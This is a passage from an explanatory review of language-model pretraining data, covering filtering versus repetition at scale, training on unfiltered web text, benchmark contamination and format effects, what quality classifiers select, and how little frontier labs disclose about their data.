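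Su and colleagues hope that better data will produce better models, which will then write and select even better data. The evidence from rewriting is mixed so far, because making the rewriter larger than 1 billion parameters brought little or no benefit with most of the prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tested. Stronger models may help more with tasks that require knowledge or careful checking, which these experiments didn't test.

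Producing the text also takes hardware. Su and colleagues rewrote only Nemotron-CC's best and worst pages because they lacked the time and resources to rewrite the roughly 3.4 trillion tokens of medium-quality text.

### The limited supply of web text

Filtering can only select from text that already exists, so for a training run of a given length, there is a best possible selection. As filters approach it, further improvements must shrink, and r for filtering must fall toward zero.

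Nobody knows how close current filters are to that limit. The savings from new public datasets did not slow before the end of 2024, but the last increase came partly from rephrasing, which creates new text instead of selecting it. Progress within a single method can end quickly, as it did when a second retraining of Ultra-FineWeb's classifier brought no further gain.

Rephrasing may extend the supply of training text, even without a stronger model to do it. Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on only 5 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, had it rewrite them, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, the mixture always beat the best result from repeating the original text. With repetition alone, the 3-billion-parameter model began to get worse after three passes.

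The best share of rewritten text rose with the compute budget in this experiment too. A developer with more compute than text could therefore use some of that compute to make useful training data, but the rewriter had no source of facts beyond the original 5 billion tokens.

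## Do the savings survive at larger scale?

In public tests, better-filtered data has kept its advantage up to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, the most compute used in any of those comparisons. The biggest frontier runs use thousands of times more. At that scale, training on the most strictly filtered public datasets would repeat the same pages dozens of times, and a larger, less selective dataset might do better.

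### The cost of repetition

A strict filter raises the average quality of the text but leaves so little that a long training run has to repeat it several times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on samples of C4 to find out what the extra passes are worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. After about 16 passes, more repetition brought very little. They summarized the results in a formula:

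D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R*, estimated at about 15, controls how quickly repeated text loses its value.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent passes' worth of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
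| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

The formula probably overestimates the value of heavy repetition. It assumes that extra passes over the same data can't make a model worse, but in practice they can. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that each additional pass does more damage than the last, especially when the model is large and the dataset small.

Repeating training text harms mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary (dense) ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types using models with the same number of parameters in use per token. At the smallest size, dense models could be trained on the same text about eight times with little harm, while mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four. At 32 passes, the mixture-of-experts models did worse than the dense models, although they did better when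 trained on fresh text. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those not used for a given token. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the damage but did not remove it.

### Should the filter depend on compute?

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers need to know how much compute they will use before they choose a filter. A model learns less from a good example each time it is repeated, so eventually a new but worse example becomes more useful.

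Their evidence comes from models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and used a popular filter to keep the best tenth. When models were trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered data gave an average accuracy 7.5 percentage points higher than the unfiltered data. Beyond 450 million examples, when each filtered pair had been seen about 35 times, the unfiltered data gave better results. *InfoLaw* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models: as good text is repeated, its value falls towards that of poor text the model hasn't seen.

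Larger language models may benefit from looser filters even without repetition. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ranked the text in Nemotron-CC by its similarity to benchmark questions, then compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. The top 3% was best below 10²¹ FLOP and the top 10% was best around 10²². The fitted curves favor 30% beyond 10²³ FLOP, though none of the runs behind them was that large. The best percentage roughly follows

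4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25.

Taken literally, the formula gives a best percentage of 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the largest current runs. But the paper warns that the formula may fail near 100%, and NVIDIA had already cleaned the Nemotron-CC text, so 100% does not mean keeping every raw web page. The best percentage also rose much more slowly when the model stayed the same size and only the number of tokens grew. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) ran similar tests with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend after accounting for noise. The case for loosening filters is therefore stronger when text is scarce.

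### Training on everything

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the most extreme option, no filter at all. The title refers to an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods that make better use of compute eventually outperform methods built on human judgment.

The researchers wanted to know which dataset gives the lowest loss when compute is no constraint. DCLM's pool of Common Crawl text has 240 trillion tokens, far too many for such a test, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and applied the filters to each sample. This kept the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered data realistic. They then trained dense models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for increasingly long periods, with a separate run for each length, and tuned the weight decay.

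The fullest comparison used the 670-million-token sample and five filters, all from DCLM's pipeline.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 100% | 670 |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 |
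| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and similar rules | 13% | 87 |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best RefinedWeb pages, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 |

Mohri and colleagues measured the average loss on held-out text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic texts. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. The smallest model never did as well when trained on it as when trained on the four larger filtered sets, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. But with 330 million parameters or more and enough training, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than any of the five filtered sets. This happened earlier with larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample.

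DCLM-Baseline was at a severe disadvantage because it had only 14 million tokens. When Mohri and colleagues increased this to 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb version had, the unfiltered sample still performed better.

### Why large models can absorb poor text

To see how much bad text a model could tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample: random strings of letters, and additional web pages with their words in random order.

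Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. Random strings did less harm to larger models, and shuffled pages eventually helped them. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. Shuffled pages still contain some information, since a page about France is likely to mention Paris whatever the order of its words.

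Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle good and bad text with separate parts of its network, while a small one has to share its limited capacity between them. They illustrate this with a simple mathematical model, a matrix that converts inputs to outputs. The matrix's rank, r, is the number of independent patterns it can represent. If different kinds of text have inputs that do not overlap, the lowest possible error is

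σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise,

where the σ² terms measure the importance of each pattern, from largest to smallest. Suppose the good text contains patterns of importance 9, 4 and 1, and the junk contains patterns of importance 6 and 2. A matrix of rank 3 learns the patterns worth 9, 6 and 4, so the junk displaces one of the good patterns. A matrix of rank 5 learns all of them, and the junk does no harm.

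This argument applies to irrelevant text but not to false text. A model trained on many pages that give Copenhagen as the capital of France should learn the wrong answer, however large it is. Mohri and colleagues therefore searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model check them. In every subject, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one, although most pages did neither. The check was small and covered only subjects with distinctive keywords.

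### How much compute would it take?

Unfiltered text took more training to outperform filtered text as the sample grew. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass through a 670-million-token sample to beat the best result with RefinedWeb's filter, about three passes with 2 billion tokens, and about ten with 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large therefore took about 150 times the compute. Larger models needed fewer passes, while an 80-million-parameter model never beat the filtered result with the largest sample.

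Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to the full 240 trillion tokens, assuming 600 training tokens per parameter in one case and four passes through the data in the other. Both extrapolations suggest that training on the unfiltered pool would overtake training on data filtered with RefinedWeb's method at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they give for the largest current runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. With four passes, the model would need roughly 170 trillion parameters.

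The projection extrapolates from results at 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many, so the exact figure is very uncertain. It also covers only RefinedWeb's filter. As compute grows, a strict filter such as DCLM-Baseline's would probably become worse than a looser one long before every filter became worse than the raw pool, so developers might have to loosen their filters well before 10³⁰ FLOP.

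Small samples also contain a smaller share of duplicates than the full archive. In one test of DCLM-Baseline, the share of near-copies rose from 33% to 83% when the crawled data grew 20-fold. The full pool may therefore contain much less new text than its size suggests, though the same is true of its filtered versions.

The measured savings also depend on the metric, because the benefits of a quality filter often show up more clearly in benchmarks than in loss. Mohri and colleagues found roughly the same trends on three easy benchmarks as in loss, but with much more noise. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, synthetic data or later stages of training.

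### Gains within the tested range

Even so, better data helped at the largest scales of the public experiments. In DCLM's tests, datasets' scores on the smallest models had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores at 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation rose to 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion parameters, so the ranking of the datasets was fairly stable. DCLM-Baseline's saving over C4 also grew with scale, from 3.1x to 6.1x.

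In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) extended the open-sci-ref comparison to nine main datasets. The gaps between datasets again widened as the models grew from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the ranking of the ordinary web datasets hardly changed. Some of the widening may occur because small models score close to chance on several tests.

The exception was MixtureVitae, which adds a lot of mathematics, code and instruction data to its web text. It ranked near the bottom at 0.13 billion parameters but almost matched FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion, so a developer who had tested only the smallest model would have rejected it.

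The new version also revises some scores. For models trained on a trillion tokens, DCLM-Baseline now averages 0.64, up from 0.57 in the first version, and Nemotron-CC-HQ averages 0.67. That gap of 0.03 is small enough to convert into compute. FineWeb-Edu's score rose by about the same amount when its training tokens increased 3.3-fold, which implies that Nemotron-CC-HQ saves roughly 3x in compute over DCLM-Baseline. This is close to the 3.2x estimated from NVIDIA's own experiment, although about three quarters of the score gap comes from two tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

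The largest comparison, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens averaged 64.8 on ten tasks when DCLM-Baseline's filter was applied to the training data and 63.3 when it wasn't. Nearly all of the difference came from MMLU and the two ARC science tests.

### Repeating good pages or adding worse ones

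These experiments mostly had enough text to avoid heavy repetition. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when good text is scarce. They trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on 252 billion tokens in total, drawn from smaller and smaller portions of DCLM-Baseline. The table gives the CORE scores.

| Passes through DCLM-Baseline text | Standard weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
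|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Stronger weight decay limits memorization, so it helped more when text was repeated more often. With stronger weight decay, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text beat a single pass over ten times as much RefinedWeb text at several compute budgets.

Repetition over ten passes still lowered the score by 2.7 points. At DCLM-Baseline's earlier rate of 4.8 points per doubling of compute, that loss is equivalent to cutting compute by about 1.5x, roughly half as much as the classifier's 2.8x saving. With standard weight decay the loss is 6.1 points, or 2.4x, which would cancel most of the classifier's benefit.

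Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, so that a few passes over RefinedWeb would beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline. Jha and colleagues found such a reversal with 80-million-parameter models, which reached a lower loss after one pass over raw Common Crawl text than after 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline. They think a moderately strict filter would probably have done better than either.

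A developer can also repeat only the best pages. Fang and colleagues made a training set of 138 billion tokens from a portion of DCLM-Baseline that contained many duplicates. Using up to five copies of each page, with more copies for better pages, gave a CORE score of 41.2, slightly higher than the 40.4 from including as many different pages as possible.

Repetition may be especially useful in languages with less text. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a 350-million-parameter German model trained on 200 billion tokens of repeated, strictly filtered text gave better answers after fine-tuning than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of randomly sampled text. Training on another filtered subset gave poor results, which suggests that only very good text is worth repeating.

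### When does the text run out?

The apparent conflict between these studies mostly disappears when we compare the size of each run with the supply of text. Mohri and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model had only one DCLM-Baseline token for every 70 parameters, while the model in DCLM's own comparison had 20 tokens per parameter and little need to repeat any.

The table shows estimates of when large runs would reach the same point, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter. These are based on the estimates of 1 trillion unique tokens for DCLM-Baseline and 4.4 trillion for the original text in Nemotron-CC.

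| Training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | Passes through DCLM-Baseline | Passes through Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 6 billion | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| 5.7 × 10²¹ | 138 billion | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10²⁵ | 5.8 trillion | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 41 | 9 |

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 41 passes through DCLM-Baseline, more than the 32 passes that gave worse results than raw text in Jha and colleagues' small models. It would need only about nine passes through Nemotron-CC, which NVIDIA designed to keep more text, but that count includes the dataset's medium- and low-quality pages. Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so they would run short of text with less compute. But they can add books, code, other languages and rephrased text, which the table leaves out.

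### What a saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP can predict

Patel and Han's runs were too short to use up even their smallest dataset, so their 12-fold saving from data does not account for any harm from repetition. Small runs also favor strict filters.

*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with small tests of data mixtures. A small run repeats scarce text less often than the full run will, so the mixture that looks best in the test may contain too much scarce text. The solution is to shrink every source in proportion to the length of the run. For example, a developer who plans to train on 41 trillion tokens from a dataset of 1 trillion should limit a 6-billion-token test to about 150 million unique tokens.

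Without such a test, a saving measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP could be too high or too low for larger runs. DCLM-Baseline's growing advantage over C4 suggests that small runs may underestimate the benefit while good text is plentiful. Somewhere above 10²⁴ FLOP, repeating the text would start to reduce DCLM-Baseline's benefit, and a developer would have to loosen the filter or produce more good text. Architecture gains that grow with compute aren't limited by the supply of good text, so data may not keep the advantage over recipes in frontier models that it had in Patel and Han's experiment.

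## How much of the gain is fit to the benchmarks?

The estimated compute saving depends on which tests are used as well as on the size of the run. Leaked test questions seem to explain little of DCLM-Baseline's advantage. However, much of Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead over DCLM-Baseline comes from a few question-answering tests. Without four of them, its estimated saving falls from 3.2x to about 1.4x.

A dataset can raise benchmark scores without making a model better in general. It may contain the test questions, so the model can memorize the answers. It may contain a lot of text in the same format as the tests, such as questions with lettered options. Or it may favor the subjects the tests cover and neglect others.

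### Leaked test questions

Many websites post exam questions with their answers, so a large web dataset will almost certainly contain some test questions. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a family of French-English models, reports that one site has a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. DCLM's data includes text from that site.

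Li and colleagues tested whether such leaks had helped DCLM-Baseline. They searched for pages that contained a test question and at least one of its answer options. For MMLU, they matched only the last sentence of each question, so that formatting differences would hide fewer copies. They deleted the matching text and trained a new 6.9-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens.

| Test | DCLM-Baseline | DCLM-Baseline without the matches |
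|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| HellaSwag | 77.9 | 78.4 |

Neither score fell. The search also flagged a larger share of pages in FineWeb-Edu (0.009%) than in DCLM-Baseline (0.007%), yet the FineWeb-Edu model scored 13.5 points lower on MMLU at this scale, so leakage can't explain DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu.

A tiny share of pages can still cover many questions. DCLM-Baseline has 3.2 billion documents, so 0.007% of them is over 200,000 pages, while MMLU has only about 14,000 test questions. Godey and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2, which includes DCLM text, and found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some matches are meaningless because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear on unrelated pages.

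OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. But the gap was 5.4 points for Mistral 7B and 8.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, although their developers used other training data. The matched questions may be easier, or all three models may have trained on them. Even if leakage caused OLMo 2's entire gap, removing the gap would lower the model's overall score by only about 1.5 points (0.24 × 6.2).

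Quality filters can make leaked test questions more common in a dataset. Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions, with their answers, among 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked them all with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of pages would make such leaked questions about 20 times as common, and DCLM-Baseline's cutoff of 10% would make them about ten times as common. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, trained on grades for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, did not noticeably favor them.

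Other checks are less reassuring about HellaSwag. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta searched for eight-token sequences that its training data shared with the tests. For HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Meta estimated high contamination and a large resulting gain. For MMLU, the method flagged so many questions that Meta couldn't estimate a gain. Such estimates compare a model's scores on flagged and unflagged questions, which may differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues avoided that problem by retraining without the matches, but this can only measure the effect of leaks their search found.

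Searches for matching text miss reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used embeddings to look for them in part of OLMo 3's training data. It estimates that reworded duplicates occur naturally at a rate of 4 in 10,000 items. Training on duplicates of some questions from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, raised accuracy by about 20 points on both those questions and others from the test. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, reworded duplicates added 2 points on the tasks they copied and 7 points on the others. Memorized answers can't explain the gains on unseen questions, so the models must also have learned something about the kind of question.

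Reworded duplicates are a particular concern for Nemotron-CC because a language model rewrote much of its text. Su and colleagues did not remove test questions from the dataset, partly because researchers disagree about how to do it and how much it matters. DCLM's result therefore can't rule out leakage in Nemotron-CC.

### Learning to answer multiple-choice questions

The format of the training text has a much clearer effect. In 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, Nemotron-CC-HQ leads DCLM-Baseline 0.66 to 0.57, and *open-sci-ref-0.01* reports the score on each test behind that lead.

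| Test | DCLM-Baseline | Nemotron-CC-HQ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.19 | 0.62 | +0.43 |
| MMLU | 0.24 | 0.50 | +0.26 |
| BoolQ | 0.69 | 0.79 | +0.10 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.44 | 0.51 | +0.07 |
| COPA | 0.79 | 0.84 | +0.05 |
| ARC Easy | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.40 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| HellaSwag | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| PIQA | 0.77 | 0.79 | +0.02 |
| WinoGrande | 0.64 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
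| LAMBADA | 0.68 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| Sum | 6.30 | 7.23 | +0.93 |

CommonsenseQA and MMLU contributed 0.69 of the total difference of 0.93, or about three quarters. Nemotron-CC-HQ led by an average of only 0.03 on the other nine tests. It was clearly worse on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

The DCLM-Baseline model scored no better on CommonsenseQA and MMLU than guessing, which would give 20% and 25%. Yet it answered 76% of the ARC Easy science questions correctly, so it had learned some school knowledge. CommonsenseQA and MMLU usually list the options in the prompt, and the model has to choose a letter. For ARC, the test software usually compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each answer. A model may know an answer without having learned to match it to a letter.

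Nemotron-CC-HQ gives a model a lot of practice at answering questions. Nearly half of its tokens come from the part with generated questions and answers, and Su and colleagues' prompt asked for multiple-choice questions, among other kinds. One published example asks what flossing can prevent and gives four options, A to D. The open-sci-ref team also thinks the generated questions and answers probably explain the MMLU result.

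A model can learn the format without generated questions if it trains for longer. DCLM-1B, which trained on 4 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, code and mathematics, scored 0.47 on MMLU and 0.62 on CommonsenseQA, almost the same as the Nemotron-CC-HQ model. The generated questions therefore seem to help a model learn the format sooner. That saves training time for a developer who needs this ability, but it isn't evidence that the model learns everything else faster.

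Format matters less in larger models. In Su and colleagues' test of 8-billion-parameter models, the DCLM-Baseline model already scored well above chance on CommonsenseQA and MMLU. The Nemotron-CC-HQ model still scored 11.7 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 5.6 higher on MMLU, together 57% of its total lead. It also gained 10 points across the two ARC tests, where knowing how to choose a letter should help much less, so better coverage of school science is a more likely explanation for that gain.

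### What do quality classifiers select?

Many developers assume that a quality classifier finds web pages that resemble its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues tested this assumption in *The data-quality illusion* (2025), later retitled *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They trained classifiers on different sets of good examples, including instructions with answers, scientific text and the ARC Easy questions themselves. They then used each classifier to filter the same web dataset at several levels of strictness and trained 350-million-parameter models on the filtered text. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating it during training.

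Stricter filters generally raised the models' scores on ARC Easy. If the filters worked by finding pages similar to the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. With most of the example sets, the predictions improved at first and then got worse as the filters became stricter. For OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters led to worse predictions than no filter. Both measures kept improving only when the good examples came from ARC Easy.

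The reason lies in how the classifier calculates its score. For an ideal classifier, the score of a page x is

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good examples and in the web data. Suppose news articles make up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while worked solutions make up 5% and 0.5%. News articles are four times as common among the good examples, but they score only 0.67, while worked solutions score 0.91. A strict filter would keep the worked solutions and drop the news. It selects pages that are unusual for the web, and these happen to be closer to common benchmarks.

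Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering improved predictions only for the highest-scoring groups, which were also the most similar to ARC Easy. In another test, they used one classifier to select 20% of the web data, and a model trained on that selection scored 50.1%. They then used the selection as the good examples for training a second classifier, and a model trained on the 1% of web pages it ranked highest scored 53.8%. By this measure, the filtered pages were better training data than the examples used to train the filter.

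Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether selecting pages by classifier score is useful beyond benchmarks. When they shuffled the words in some documents, training on cleaner text mostly improved predictions of the dirtier text too. Training on pages with higher classifier scores did not generally improve predictions of lower-scoring pages. They conclude that these filters mainly make training data more like the benchmarks, but that they also remove bad text on a large scale, which is useful for almost any purpose. Most of their experiments used small models and a single benchmark, so they can't show how much of DCLM-Baseline's saving comes from each effect.

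Classifiers also respond to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. It then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two that NVIDIA trained for Nemotron-CC.

| Classifier | Average score, original pages | Average score, Wikipedia style |
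|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral grades | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron-4 grades | 1.18 | 1.59 |

Rewriting raised 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, from a score of 2 or lower to at least 3, FineWeb-Edu's cutoff. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined. The language model whose grades the classifier copies may be part of the problem. Human graders who followed the same instructions scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose classifier scores had changed the most after rewriting, so the difference is probably smaller for typical pages.

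A higher score for a rewritten page may be correct, since clearer text may be easier to learn from. Su and colleagues got better models by rewriting poor pages in Wikipedia's style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train any models, so their results don't show whether the higher scores reflect a harmless preference for clear writing or a bias that wastes training data.

Godey and colleagues trained the Gaperon models on pages chosen for good writing and meaningful content instead of educational value. A language model used as a judge generally rated the Gaperon models' writing above that of similar models, in both French and English. But they did worse than most models of their size on benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. The project also used an unusual training recipe, so the data may not be the only cause of these results.

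### Is aiming at the tests a kind of progress?

A developer can also openly choose data to suit a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that every selection method has a target, because researchers try several versions and keep the one with the best scores. Li and colleagues, for example, chose DCLM-Baseline's good examples by comparing CORE scores. The paper's own method makes its target explicit. It ranks web pages by their similarity to questions from ten standard tests, and it reached the same average on those tests with 1.8 times less compute than DCLM's classifier needed on the same pages.

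Memorized answers don't explain this saving. The researchers used only questions from the tests' training sets and removed copies of the test questions from the web data. Leaving the copies in changed the average score by just 0.2 points.

But the saving did not carry over to other tests. The researchers assembled 39 other benchmarks and used them as an alternative target and as a check. The table shows average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

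| How the pages were chosen | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Aiming at the ten tests gave the best result on those tests and the worst on the others. A developer who looked only at the first column would see a large compute saving and miss the loss in the second. DCLM's classifier did well on both sets of tests, which suggests its benefits are fairly general. However, the 39 tests come from DCLM's own collection, so they aren't a fully independent check.

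Targeting fewer benchmarks had larger side effects on the others. In smaller runs, choosing pages for HellaSwag alone gave 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, while choosing them for MMLU alone gave 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag. When the researchers added the 39 benchmarks to the target one by one, the average score on the ten standard tests hardly changed for the first five and then rose steadily.

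This supports the view that matching data to the abilities people want is real progress, at least for those abilities. Millidge's case for data also rests on the idea that better datasets suit the tasks people care about. A model that learns school science with half the compute is more useful to a student, even if it is no better at continuing a novel. Researchers go wrong when they treat a compute saving on a few tests as a saving for language models in general.

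### How the choice of test changes the saving

The saving from using one dataset instead of another can differ widely between tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared pages chosen for the ten tests with the whole of Nemotron-CC and found an average saving of 4.7x, but the saving varied almost sixfold from test to test.

| Test | Compute saving |
|---|---|
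| ARC Easy | 10.4× |
| PIQA | 9.5× |
| MMLU | 5.2× |
| WebQuestions | 2.8× |
| WinoGrande | 1.8× |

The paper suggests that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in certain pages. WinoGrande, by contrast, tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, a skill it can learn from almost any text.

The estimate for Nemotron-CC-HQ is just as sensitive. It uses an exchange rate from DCLM's experiments, under which DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu counts as a 4.2x saving. The table shows the estimate recalculated with fewer of Su and colleagues' ten tests.

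| Tests included | DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu | Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead over DCLM-Baseline | Estimated saving over DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2× |
| Without MMLU and CommonsenseQA | 1.7 | 1.7 | about 4× |
| Also without the two ARC tests | 2.3 | 0.6 | about 1.4× |

Leaving out MMLU and CommonsenseQA doesn't lower the estimate, because DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu depends on the same two tests. Leaving out ARC as well removes most of the saving. These figures are very rough, since the 4.2x rate comes from CORE and may not hold for a handful of tests. The Pile's poor result on OLMES probably also reflects the choice of tests.

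Code and mathematics can even reverse the result. When Li and colleagues added well-rated GitHub code to DCLM-Baseline, the CORE score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 31.7 to 30.0. At that scale, the drop is equivalent to losing about a third of the compute, although some of it could be noise. A programming test would very probably have shown a large gain.

Li and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and trained it on about 3% more, 80 billion tokens of instructions with answers. Its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, rose from 2.1% to 52.5%, while its general score, CORE, fell from 56.0 to 55.0. The 6.1x saving from C4 to DCLM-Baseline is also based on CORE, so it doesn't show how much compute the newer dataset would save in training a model for programming or mathematics.

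## How do unpublished lab recipes bias the comparison?

The public datasets come from open teams, but the companies that build the strongest models mostly don't publish their work, so outsiders can't tell how good the best training data is. This secrecy probably also makes data research look cheaper than it was, because open teams could reuse ideas and models that companies had already paid for. It could bias the comparison between data and training recipes in either direction, since frontier labs keep both kinds of improvement to themselves.

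### What developers disclose

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reveal far more about architecture than about data. Users need the exact architecture to run a model, so releasing the weights reveals it, but developers don't have to release the training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, published that DeepSeek-V3's expert layers have 256 specialized subnetworks, eight of which process each token, but it did not release the model's training text. Moonshot AI described the version of the Muon optimizer it used to train Kimi K2 without releasing the 15.5 trillion tokens of text.

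Li and colleagues observe that details about training sets are becoming rarer, even for open-weight models. The documentation for Llama, Mistral and Gemma describes the data only in broad terms, if at all. Li and colleagues compared their own model with seven open-weight models trained on private data, but list no token count for three of the seven.

Outsiders often don't know even the training compute of fully closed models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. For the large proprietary ones, they could find only one website's estimates of parameter and token counts.

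NVIDIA is a partial exception. It released Nemotron-CC with its classifiers and code, but more than half of the text in NVIDIA's 15-trillion-token training run came from other sources.

### How good is private data?

Comparing whole models gives a rough idea of the gap between public and private data. Li and colleagues trained their best model on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, code and mathematics. The table compares it with models of similar size trained on private data.

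| Model | Tokens (trillions) | CORE | MMLU | All 53 DCLM tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM 7B (public data) | 2.6 | 57.1 | 63.7 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 8B | 6 | 57.8 | 64.3 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 57.6 | 66.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | not listed | 57.5 | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Phi-3 7B | not listed | 61.0 | 69.9 | 57.9 |

The DCLM model came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. This ratio doesn't show how much better the public data was, because Meta overtrained Llama 3 8B far more, with almost 1,900 tokens per parameter against about 370 for the DCLM model. Gemma, which scored similarly to both, used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the DCLM model.

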